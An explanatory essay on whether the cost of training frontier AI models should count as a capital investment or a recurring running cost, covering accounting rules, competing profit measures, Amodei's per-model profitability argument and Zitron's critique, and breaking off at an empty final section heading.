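# Frontier AI training costs as a recurring expense or a one-off investment

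## What training a model costs and how accounts record it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Each spends a large sum developing a model, sells access to it, and within months releases a better one that replaces it for many uses.

Training is the computing that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model each time a user sends it a request. Inference costs rise with use, but the company pays for training before the first sale, and the amount is the same whether the model attracts a thousand customers or a hundred million.

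Economists, investors and AI companies disagree about whether training is an investment or a recurring expense. If it is an investment, like a factory, each model's sales repay the cost of training it. If it is closer to rent, the company has to pay it again with every new model just to keep its existing customers. A company with the same sales and bank balance can look healthy under the first view and deeply unprofitable under the second.

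### What goes into the bill

Newspapers usually report the cost of the final training run, the single long computation that produces a released model's weights. Analysts can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the price of a chip-hour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, used this method for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $350 million.

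When the size of the cluster isn't publicly known, analysts estimate the cost of a training run from the number of arithmetic operations it used. They divide that number by the operations one chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price of a chip. Utilisation complicates the calculation because chips in real use run far below their peak speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent of peak for the main phase of training. Under its assumptions, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs between about $12 million, with high utilisation and low chip prices, and about $56 million, with low utilisation and high prices. Published estimates of the cost of final runs are usually about this uncertain.

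The most famous figure of this kind came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which estimated in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. DeepSeek noted in the same report that this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments, but much of the coverage omitted that caveat.

Cottier and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic attempt to estimate these costs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They priced final training runs in two ways. The first counted only the part of the chips' value that each run used up, with 23 percent added for networking, plus the energy. The second used the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider, which gave figures about twice as large on average. Cottier and colleagues thought the cloud price was too high because developers mostly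 own their chips or rent them on private terms. By the first method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and at that pace the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. The two methods reflect the wider dispute over whether computing is an asset that a run wears down or a service that the developer buys by the hour.

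The final training run is a small part of what a new model costs. Denain and Wu describe how a company first pays for experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before a big run, models that it never releases, and synthetic data, which is material that models generate for other models to learn from. After the main phase of training, the developer refines the model in post-training, using examples of good answers and scoring the model's attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final run when it went into a released model, so their estimates do not define the final run too narrowly.

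Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing costs at three AI companies. At OpenAI, they made up 9.6 percent of about $5 billion in 2024. At Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, they made up 12.3 percent of $216 million in the year to mid-2025. At MiniMax, another Chinese company, they made up 22.6 percent of $141 million in the year to September 2025.

These are rough numbers. The OpenAI total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million; without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 percent. Still, the OpenAI estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of five before the final run made up half of the total. The percentages are shares of spending, and the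 final run's share of the computation is larger because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Looking only at final training runs can give the wrong idea of whether spending is rising or falling. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less computing than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to development rather than serving customers.

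Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of a handful of models, including experiments. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy only 2 to 6 percent. The staff figures include the equity that employees receive on top of their salaries; without it, they fall to between 19 and 33 percent. The question of whether equity pay is a real cost arises again, with larger sums involved, when companies report their profits.

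Data is the training cost that outsiders can see least. The breakdown by Cottier and colleagues has no separate entry for it. The computing used to generate synthetic data falls under research computing, and developers rarely disclose what they pay publishers for text or contractors for writing and grading answers.

### Expensing and capitalising

A company can expense a cost, which means charging all of it against profit in the period when the cost is incurred, or capitalise it, which means recording it as an asset and charging it against profit gradually over the asset's useful life. The gradual charge is called amortisation for intangible assets, such as software, and depreciation for physical ones, such as chips.

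Suppose a developer spends $600 million creating a model at the start of year one. For two years, it receives $500 million a year from selling access and spends $100 million a year serving customers. It has no other costs, and the model is worthless after that.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost of serving customers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
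| Profit if the developer expenses the $600 million | −200 | 400 | 200 |
| Profit if it capitalises the $600 million over two years | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Both profit rows describe the same cash flows on the same dates, and the developer ends up $200 million ahead in each. Capitalising moves $300 million of cost from year one to year two, which turns a loss followed by a large profit into two modest profits.

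The figures in the capitalised row depend on an estimated two-year life. With a three-year life, the first year's profit would be $200 million. If a rival brought out a better model and sales stopped after twelve months, the developer would have to write off the remaining $300 million at once and report a $200 million loss for year one, the same as if it had expensed the cost from the start. In a growing company, the gap between the two methods lasts beyond the first year, because each year's development bill is larger and comes before the sales it is meant to produce.

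Outside estimates of OpenAI's 2024 computing spending depend on the assumed amortisation schedule. Investor documents listed $3 billion for training computing and $1 billion for research computing, which OpenAI had amortised over "multiple years". To estimate actual spending, Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure to $2 billion, bringing the total to $5 billion. A three-year schedule would have made the research figure $3 billion and the total $6 billion.

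A developer that owns its chips records them as an asset and depreciates them, and the depreciation on chips used for research becomes part of its development cost. A developer that rents chips, as OpenAI did for nearly all its computing in 2024, pays a fee that already covers the owner's depreciation. Two companies could therefore run identical training and record different costs for the year, depending on who owned the chips and how long the owner expected them to last.

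### What the rules require

A company cannot choose whichever row of the table it prefers. In the United States, companies must expense research and development costs as they incur them under ASC 730, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) standard on research and development. The rule dates from 1974, and the board reasoned that the benefits of a research project are too uncertain, when the company spends the money, to count as an asset. The main exception is equipment with an alternative future use. If a developer buys chips for one experiment and can use them for the next, it capitalises the chips and treats their depreciation as a research cost.

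Software, however, has its own accounting standards, and a trained model is arguably software. ASC 985-20 covers software that customers buy and take away. ASC 350-40 covers "internal-use" software, which, despite its name, includes programs that a company runs on its own servers and lets customers use over the internet. A model behind a chatbot or a paid programming interface would fall under ASC 350-40. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, the internal-use guidance began as a 1998 statement based on the assumption that software projects move through stages in a fixed order. Companies expensed planning costs, capitalised most building costs, and expensed costs after launch.

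Few people still build software in the sequence of stages that the old accounting rules assumed. In September 2025, FASB released an amendment, ASU 2025-06, that removes the stages (Lugo, *FASB Unveils New Rules Streamlining Internal Software Accounting for Modern Development Methods*). Under the new rules, a company must capitalise software costs once management has authorised the project and committed the money, and once it is probable that the company will finish the software and use it as intended (RSM, 2025). The requirement does not apply if there is "significant development uncertainty".

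The amendment, as quoted by Deloitte, gives two signs of such uncertainty. The first is that the software has "technological innovations or novel, unique, or unproven functions or features" and coding and testing have not yet resolved the doubts about them. The second is that the company has not identified the software's main performance requirements or is still substantially revising them.

Companies must apply the amendment for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027 but may adopt it sooner, according to CFGI's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software*. Until they adopt it, they still use the project stages. KPMG notes that the board did not change the standard for software sold to customers. Crowe's *ASU 2025-06* stresses that the board does not expect the amendment to materially change what companies capitalise for most internal-use projects.

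Under the uncertainty test, the cost of training a frontier model is probably an expense. Developers train these models to get novel abilities, and they learn what a model can do by training and then testing it, by which time they have spent most of the money. A company might persuade its auditor that the doubts were settled by the time the final run began, because developers run small experiments to predict how a large run will turn out, and management has certainly committed the funds by then. But that argument applies only to the final run, and final runs were about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The other nine tenths would remain an expense.

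The international standard, IAS 38, looks more generous at first. It draws a line between research, which is investigation in search of new knowledge, and development, which applies that knowledge to the design of a new or much improved product. Companies expense research in all cases. They must capitalise development once they can show that:

- completing the asset is technically feasible;
- they intend to complete it;
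- they are able to use or sell it;
- it will probably bring in future benefits;
- they have the resources to finish;
- they can measure the cost reliably.

Two further provisions greatly limit what a company can record as an asset. If it cannot separate the research phase from the development phase, it treats all the spending as research. And once it has expensed a cost, it cannot later move that cost into the asset. Both provisions affect model building because experiments, abandoned runs and refinements overlap, a single cluster serves all of them, and proof of feasibility tends to come late.

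In practice, developers record training costs as expenses. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, Anthropic reported $18.8 billion of "compute and infrastructure expense" for the first nine months of 2026, which covers both development and serving customers. MiniMax and Z.ai are listed in Hong Kong, where companies report under international standards or close local equivalents. Epoch AI found that they also include research computing in their operating expenses, where it made up 45 percent of the total at MiniMax and 59 percent at Z.ai.

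So people who call training a capital cost are usually making an economic claim, not describing how companies keep their books. The claim may still be right. Accounting standards favour caution and figures that an auditor can check, and they keep off the balance sheet much that an economist would count as wealth. Statisticians who compile national accounts, by contrast, treat business software and research as investment and spread the cost over several years. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats each released model as a capital asset and measures how quickly it loses value. It separates that asset from the know-how a developer carries into its next models, and notes that no developer discloses how its spending divides between the two. Company accounts don't show the split either, because they record the whole sum as an expense.

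The same cost can change category when the law changes, as it has under US tax rules. Starting with the 2022 tax year, a 2017 law stopped companies from deducting research spending, including software development, all at once. They had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for research abroad. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with that tax year, but kept the fifteen-year period for foreign research.

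### Four ways to state a profit

Development costs are so large that a developer's earnings depend heavily on which costs are counted. People commonly use four measures of earnings and often quote them as if they were interchangeable.

Operating profit is revenue less the costs of running the business. These costs include salaries, computing and research, but not interest or tax (Fortune, 2026, on Anthropic's results). Because developers record development spending as an expense when they incur it, this year's operating profit is reduced by the cost of models that will earn their revenue next year. In the worked example, operating profit is the row that begins with a loss of $200 million.

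Operating income differs from net income, which also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Those changes in value have been very large at AI companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the press, showed an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Most of the difference reflects a rise in the value of securities that investors hold in the company. That rise is unrelated to training, so the net loss is not evidence of whether models pay for themselves.

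Adjusted operating income is operating profit before certain costs that the company chooses to exclude, and no accounting standard specifies which ones. Anthropic excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Sacra reports that in the third quarter of 2026 this turned an operating loss of $567 million into an adjusted margin of 15 percent on revenue of $17 billion. The exclusions must therefore have totaled about $3.1 billion, including about $2 billion for matching donations. The adjusted figure still deducts the computing costs of training the next model, but it omits the part of researchers' pay that comes as shares. Cottier and colleagues estimate that shares given to staff are a substantial part of a model's cost.

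Profit excluding training shows whether a company would make money if it stopped developing models and kept selling the ones it has. There is no agreed definition. Some people add back only the final training run, others all research computing, and others researchers' salaries as well. Final runs may be only a tenth of research computing, so the results can differ by billions of dollars. In the worked example the figure is $400 million in each year, which would be a fair description only if the developer never needed another model. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at $5.2 billion, and its research computing at $4.1 billion. Adding that computing back leaves a loss of $1.1 billion, because staff and overheads are still counted. Gross margin excludes more, subtracting only the cost of serving customers from revenue.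 Press reports put Anthropic's at 40 percent for the same year.

Cash flow records money when it is received or paid. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, while its accounts showed an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Costs that a company pays in shares reduce its profit but not its cash, which explains part of the gap. Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's stock-market prospectus, and cited positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. Sacra's figures show an operating loss of about $0.7 billion for the same six months.

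Cash flow from operations excludes what a company pays to buy equipment, which appears separately as investment. A developer that buys its chips outright can therefore report stronger operating cash flow than one that rents the same chips, even if both train the same model in the same month.

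## The view that each model is an investment that repays itself

An AI company can lose more money every year even if each of its models makes a profit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known version of this argument in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. When Collison asked how the business could work if a company pays for training up front and the model then quickly loses value, Amodei answered with a hypothetical example.

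### Amodei's example

A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023. The model brings in $200 million in 2024, and that same year the company spends $1 billion training its successor. The successor brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on a third model.

| $ billion | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result for the year | Eventual profit on the model trained that year |
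|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 | 10, if the pattern continues |

The last two columns describe the same payments. The company's result for 2024 is the first model's sales minus the cost of the second model, which is ten times as expensive. The profit on a model is its sales minus its own cost. If the company could capitalise each model and charge the whole cost against the following year's sales, its accounts would show the profits in the last column, each a year later.

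Start-ups usually lose money before they make it, and Amodei said that an AI company repeats this pattern with every model. He also compared such a company to a drug company that develops one drug, then uses the success to develop ten. Collison suggested that a model might pay back its cost in nine to twelve months. Amodei wouldn't confirm any figure and said only that, model by model, the business "looks very viable".

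The example works only if customers pay ten times as much for each new model. Amodei said they might, because ten times the spending could take a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, which pharmaceutical companies often consider worth about ten times as much. Anthropic's own revenue had grown at roughly that pace, from nothing at the start of 2023 to about $100 million that year, $1 billion the next, and an annual rate of more than $4 billion by mid-2025. This is good evidence that demand can grow tenfold in a year from a small base, but weaker evidence that spending ten times as much on training caused the growth, because Anthropic was also launching products and hiring salespeople.

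### What the example assumes

Amodei called his example "cartoonish" because it left out the cost of inference. A model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million repays its cost only if the company keeps at least half of the revenue after paying to serve customers. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at 40 percent. At that margin, the model would leave $80 million after serving costs and lose $20 million overall.

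In 2026, Amodei gave a version that includes inference on the Dwarkesh Podcast, stressing that these numbers were also invented. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion. The company meanwhile spends $10 billion on the successor and loses $7 billion for the year. The model can cover the cost of serving customers and still make money because its revenue is now four times the training cost instead of twice.

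Neither version includes salaries or marketing, and both use a single figure for the cost of training. If the $100 million covered only the final training run, and the company divided its research computing as OpenAI did in 2024, research computing would cost about $1 billion in total, far more than the $200 million in revenue. The argument works only if the training cost also includes experiments and abandoned models.

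The example also assumes that every model sells for exactly one year. A model would do better than the table shows if it sold for longer, and worse if it lost its customers after a few months. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated that GPT-5 was not OpenAI's leading model for long enough to recover its development cost.

Finally, Amodei's example assumes that the return stays the same as spending grows. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a commentary on the interview, points out that when a model costs $10 billion, customers must still value the improvement enough to double the company's money, as they did at $100 million. The commentary also raises a problem that the example leaves out. If developers of freely available models match a $10 billion model within six months, customers have little reason to keep paying a premium for it, and the company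 may never receive the second half of its return.

### The economists' version

Economists have a simple condition for when such an investment makes sense. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, use it in a model of service firms that choose between human teams and AI. The supplier of the AI pays a one-time cost F to train a model. It then serves each unit of usage at a constant cost c and sells it at a higher price p. U is the usage that the supplier expects over the model's whole life, with later usage discounted because money received later is worth less. The supplier trains the model if

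(p − c) × U ≥ F

Suppose training costs $1 billion, and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, sell for $10 and cost $4 to produce. The supplier earns $6 on each million, so it must sell about 167 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. If competition pushed the price down to $7, the supplier would have to sell about 333 trillion.

The idea comes from Paul Romer's 1990 theory of economic growth, in which a firm pays once for a design and can then use it in any number of products. The more products the firm sells, the less the design costs per unit. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) likewise spread the cost of training over the number of times organisations use the system. A $1 billion model adds one cent to the cost of each request if it answers 100 billion requests, and a tenth of a cent if it answers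 a trillion.

The best theoretical argument for calling training an investment is that the company pays once for something it can sell any number of times without wearing it out. But the condition also shows how the investment can fail. Once the supplier has trained the model, it can't get F back by withdrawing the model, so it does better to keep selling at any price above c than to stop. Two suppliers with equally good models can therefore compete the price down until neither recovers its training cost. Romer's inventors had patents to prevent this. An AI company can keep its weights secret, but it can't stop a rival from training something just as good.

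Neither paper explains how much a model will be used. Banerjee and colleagues take the number of deployments as given, and Banerjee and Wang's supplier trains one model and never replaces it. A company can therefore use their condition to decide when to train, but the condition doesn't show investors whether frontier models meet it.

Replacing models also makes it harder to decide which sales to credit to the new one. In Amodei's example, the 2024 model brings in $2 billion. If the 2023 model could have kept earning $200 million a year without it, the new model added only $1.8 billion. If rivals would have taken all of the 2023 model's customers, the whole $2 billion is a return on the new model. So the faster an old model would lose its customers, the stronger the case for training the next one, even though losing customers quickly makes it harder for any model to repay its own cost.

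### Profit apart from training

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a simpler claim in the same month as Amodei's interview. A week after GPT-5 launched, he told reporters over dinner that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" and that, without the cost of training, "we'd be a very profitable company" (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025). He added that OpenAI would always be training the next model.

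Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, was also at the dinner, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. The hosts of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* attended too and later described Altman turning to Lightcap for confirmation. Lightcap hesitated and answered, "we're pretty close", according to a passage from the episode that Hacker News commenter 827a quoted.

Lightcap's answer contradicts the claim that OpenAI would be very profitable without training, but not the claim about inference, because a company can charge more than it costs to run its models and still spend the difference on salaries, marketing and offices. The estimates by Sevilla and colleagues fit his answer better than Altman's. They estimate that OpenAI's revenue was about $6 billion from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. Inference cost about $4 billion,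 staff outside research about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion. That left OpenAI roughly at break-even before research and development and before paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. They were least sure of the marketing figure, which assumes that marketing had grown in line with revenue since 2024. They also had to guess how much of OpenAI's share-based pay went to people who don't do research.

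Altman later put the argument differently in a podcast interview that Search Engine Journal quoted. He said that OpenAI would be profitable much earlier if its training costs weren't growing so much, and that inference would eventually outweigh training. This claim is more defensible because OpenAI can't do without training but might one day stop increasing its spending on it.

By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both presenting their profitability with and without training costs, according to SiliconANGLE's *The $100B question* (2026). The article objects that training has become part of the cost of goods sold, the direct cost of what a company sells. That isn't quite right as accounting, because cost of goods sold rises with sales and a training bill doesn't, but the objection is fair in that the company has to keep paying for training. The article also reports that GPT-4 cost about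 $150 million to train and an estimated $2.3 billion to run over two years. These figures support the investment view because training is a small part of the total, but the $150 million leaves out most of the research behind the model.

Neither of the two figures tests Amodei's argument. In his example, the company would report a loss of $800 million for 2024 with training costs included and a profit of $200 million without them. The first model made a profit of $100 million, which neither figure shows. If that model had brought in only $60 million, the company could still show investors a $60 million profit excluding training costs, although the model had lost $40 million. To find out whether a model repaid its cost, an investor needs to know that cost, which the figure without training leaves out.

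### Training as a steady share of computing

In 2026, Amodei described to Patel a company whose training costs no longer multiply. It spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training and half for inference. The $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. He said he expected the industry to reach this point in a year or two.

The general rule is easy to derive. Call the computing budget K, the share of it that goes to training s, and the gross margin m. Serving customers costs (1 − s)K, which is a fraction (1 − m) of revenue. Revenue is therefore (1 − s)K / (1 − m), and subtracting the computing budget gives

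profit = K × (m − s) / (1 − m)

The company makes money when its gross margin is larger than the share of its computing that goes to training. Amodei's numbers imply a margin of 67 percent and a training share of 50 percent. With a 40 percent margin and the same training share, the company would lose about $17 billion on every $100 billion it spent on computing, before salaries.

Amodei thinks the training share will settle somewhere in the middle because of diminishing returns. A company that raised its training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion would get a model only 1.4 times as large, and it might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. A company that spent everything on training would have no revenue with which to buy next year's computing power.

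Profit in any one year would then depend mostly on how well the company had predicted demand, because it must commit to data centres a year or two ahead. If customers wanted $200 billion of service instead of $150 billion, inference would take up about $67 billion of the computing, leaving $33 billion for training and a profit of $100 billion. If they wanted only $90 billion, the company would have $70 billion of computing left for training and lose $10 billion. Amodei concluded that there is no single moment at which an AI company stops investing and starts to earn.

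In this version, Amodei concedes that the cost of training recurs. Patel suggested to him that a company that didn't train its next model would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Amodei had already said much the same, that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and have no demand. In his steady state, the company spends roughly as much on each model as on the one before. He still maintains that the gross profit from inference will be larger than this recurring cost.

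His 2025 argument that yearly losses hide profitable models doesn't apply to such a company. A model that costs $50 billion to train and earns $100 billion after serving costs makes a $50 billion profit, and the company's accounts show the same profit each year. The two ways of counting differ only while training costs are rising.

### How the losses could end

The more each model earns, the faster training costs can rise before a company loses money. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on its next model this year while selling the previous one. The table shows its profit or loss for the year if each model earns two or three times its training cost, after subtracting the cost of serving customers. The bottom right corner, for example, is for a company whose last model also cost $10 billion and earned $30 billion.

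| Cost of the new model compared with the last | Result if models earn twice their cost ($ billion) | Result if models earn three times their cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | −8 | −7 |
| 3 times | −3.3 | 0 |
| 2 times | 0 | 5 |
| The same | 10 | 20 |

The losses can end while training costs are still growing, as long as those costs grow by a smaller factor than the return on each model. Amodei told Patel that computing was growing about threefold a year, and Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final runs had grown 2.4 times a year. Both rates are far slower than the tenfold growth in Amodei's examples. At threefold growth, a company whose models earned three times their cost would break even on computing, so growth alone wouldn't explain large losses at that pace.

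Amodei expects growth in training to slow because computing can't keep tripling for long, even if AI raises economic growth to between 10 and 20 percent a year, as he thinks it may. Patel doubted that profits would follow. He argued that a company can charge high prices only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it can never stop trying to improve. Amodei replied that the industry would have three or four companies selling somewhat different models, as cloud computing does, and that so few competitors wouldn't drive margins to zero. He had in mind a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to sell and the price stays above cost. He allowed that this might fail if AI models learned to build other models and the ability spread to everyone.

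I don't think the Cournot argument is enough to show that each model repays its investment. It explains why the price would stay above the cost of serving customers, but the margin also has to be large enough to pay for training, and Amodei expects companies to compete by raising their research budgets.

Revenue can also grow faster than training costs. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose to $11.6 billion from $4.7 billion the quarter before. Amodei had told Patel that a profit was possible in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, but it was smaller than the roughly $2 billion the company recorded for matching donations.

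Amodei told Collison that if models stopped improving, a company would take a one-time loss on a model that cost a lot and brought in no extra revenue. In his example, the first two models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, and the third cost $10 billion. If the third were no better than the second and revenue stayed at $2 billion a year, the company would have to keep its customers for more than four years, without paying for any more training, to recover its losses. Because each model costs so much more than the last, a run of profitable models is weak evidence that the company will come out ahead.

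A company also could not end its losses simply by deciding to stop training. Xie Siyuan, an investor interviewed for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), argued that the leading companies would quickly become profitable if the whole industry stopped expanding and scaling up. The same article reports that Anthropic has committed more than $600 billion to computing, partly under long contracts that are hard to cancel. If Anthropic stopped training, it would still owe that money and would have to find paying customers for the chips its researchers no longer used.

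## The view that training is a running cost of staying in business

The numbers in Amodei's example could all be right without showing that training is an investment. Suppose a shop pays $1 million a year in rent and earns $2 million a year before paying it. The shop earns back each year's rent twice over, just as the company in his example earns back the cost of each model, but it has nothing left from last year's rent and must pay again to stay open. Any cost that a profitable company can't do without will look like a good investment by this measure. On the running-cost view, the test is what the company would have left if it stopped paying for training.

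### What happens if a company stops

A cement maker that stops building plants can sell cement from its existing ones for decades. An AI company that stops training still has its models, which don't wear out, but its customers can switch to a better model from a competitor. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei accepted that such a company would lose demand. If so, much of each year's training bill is spent to keep revenue the company already has.

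Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and its only other cost is the $6 billion it spends each year on a new model to keep its earnings level. Its profit is $10 billion excluding training and $4 billion including it. If it stops training, it keeps the whole $10 billion in the first year. If earnings then halve every year, it collects about $20 billion in total. If it keeps training, it collects the same amount in five years and still has a business.

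An investor who values companies at ten times their annual profit would pay $100 billion based on the $10 billion figure and $40 billion based on the $4 billion figure. The company could earn the $10 billion only once, and only by stopping training and starting to wind itself down. If its margins lasted just two months after that, as Patel suggested to Amodei, it would earn less than $2 billion.

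Anthropic's prospectus supports the premise that a lab must keep training models to stay in business. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so this warning isn't a forecast. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic could stop training and rely on its current models.

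Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's models slipped in quality relative to its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent that quarter, after more than doubling in the previous one. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip, so the slowdown can't be attributed entirely to the models. Revenue still grew, which suggests that a company that falls behind for a few months will grow more slowly before it starts to lose customers.

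### Zitron's argument

Edward Zitron, a public relations consultant whose newsletter argues that generative AI is a bubble, is the writer most associated with this view. In *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic*, published in February 2026, he wrote, "Training is opex [operating expenses], and should be part of gross margins."

Zitron concludes that training is an unavoidable cost of doing business and will never go away. His first reason is that the word "training" covers everything from building a new model to refining an existing one and fixing its faults, though it sounds like something a company finishes. His second is Amodei's admission about what would happen to a company that stopped training.

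Zitron also rejects the idea of a profit on each model. In the version of Amodei's example that Zitron quotes, a company brings in $300 million in a year and spends $1 billion on its next model. Zitron replies that a company is profitable when it makes more money than it spends, and that this one doesn't. That is true, but Amodei says so too, and Zitron doesn't address Amodei's explanation that training costs are growing.

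A month later, Zitron's *Why Are We Still Doing This?* compared training to raw materials. Zitron argued that gross margin normally counts the materials and labour that go into a product, and that training is just as necessary to an AI model as inference. He called it deceptive to leave training out of gross margin. He quoted a report in The Information that Anthropic had projected gross margins above 70 percent by 2027 and OpenAI at least 70 percent by 2029, which would be close to those of listed software companies.

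That comparison with software companies is the most persuasive part of his complaint. AI companies follow the usual software practice of leaving research out of gross margin. But investors like a high gross margin in software partly because customers tend to stay even if the product improves slowly. The same 70 percent margin is worth much less to a company that has to spend most of it on keeping up.

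In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron was equally unimpressed by the news in May 2026 that Anthropic expected its first quarterly operating profit. He pointed out that SpaceX was charging Anthropic a reduced fee for computing in May and June, before the price rose to $1.25 billion a month. He also guessed that Anthropic might have cut back on training to free up chips for customers. He compared the result to that of WeWork, an office-rental company that had called itself profitable after leaving out some of the costs of doing business.

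The guess about training is plausible, because Amodei had said that unexpectedly high demand leaves less for research and raises profit. Profit earned that way comes partly from spending less on the next model. But most of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of the year still went to development, so any cut can't have been drastic.

For years Zitron made a stronger claim, that AI companies lose money even on serving paying customers. The journalist Garrison Lovely showed that this was wrong in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, using OpenAI's audited accounts, which a source had leaked to Zitron. OpenAI kept 43 percent of its 2025 revenue after the cost of serving customers. Lovely said that Zitron then moved the goalposts by arguing that training belongs in gross margin. The two claims are different, but Zitron had been making the second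 since at least February, four months before the leak. His earlier *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* had also complained that "profitable" inference left out training and staff.

Lovely's more important point is that a company that loses money on each customer goes bankrupt faster as it grows, while one that makes money on each customer can pay for even a very large fixed cost if it grows enough. This is right for a cost that stays fixed, but it doesn't settle whether growth will pay for training, because training costs have been rising too. After the cost of serving its customers, OpenAI earned about $4.5 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, but it spent over $11 billion more on research and development.

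Other critics made the point less directly. Zaruko (2026), a consultancy, wrote that the two versions of profit, with and without training costs, were the most revealing thing in OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaked accounts. The investor Paul Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, described Anthropic as a bank with a money-losing AI business on the side. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest on its cash, more than its operating loss, and Kedrosky noted that the interest would disappear as the company spent the cash. That loss includes training costs, so he counts the next model as a cost of this year's business.

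### Training as a cost of goods sold

SiliconANGLE, which also counts training as a cost of goods sold, wrote that investors see accounts like those of a software business when training costs are left out, and like those of one of the most capital-intensive industries when they are included. It compared AI companies to Amazon's cloud business and to the telecoms networks of the 1990s. But those companies were buying equipment that would serve customers for years, so the comparison fits the investment view better than the claim that training is a cost of goods sold.

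Moving training into the cost of sales changes the numbers substantially. The table uses Epoch AI figures for three developers in 2025. Research computing stands in for training, and inference computing for the cost of serving customers.

| Developer and period | Revenue ($ million) | Share left after inference computing | Share left after inference and research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | 4,500 | 40% | −51% |
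| MiniMax, first nine months | 53 | 28% | −240% |
| Z.ai, first half | 27 | 67% | −611% |

Z.ai has the best margin by the usual definition. It has the worst by Zitron's because it spent $183 million on research computing and had only $27 million of sales.

This is a good reason to keep training out of gross margin, which is supposed to show what a company earns from selling a bit more. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* gives the example of a widget factory, where each extra widget needs more raw material but no more machines. Answering one more request takes no more training, so Zitron's comparison of training to raw materials fails. A developer that priced each request as if it used up some training would turn away customers worth having.

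Rent, like training, doesn't rise with each sale, but it is still a running cost. Economists call a cost quasi-fixed if it doesn't depend on how much a company sells but disappears if the company closes. The next model's training bill fits that description well. The running-cost view is therefore stronger without the claim about cost of goods sold. It can rest entirely on the claim that money a company must spend to stay open isn't profit.

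### What the US regulator says about leaving out recurring costs

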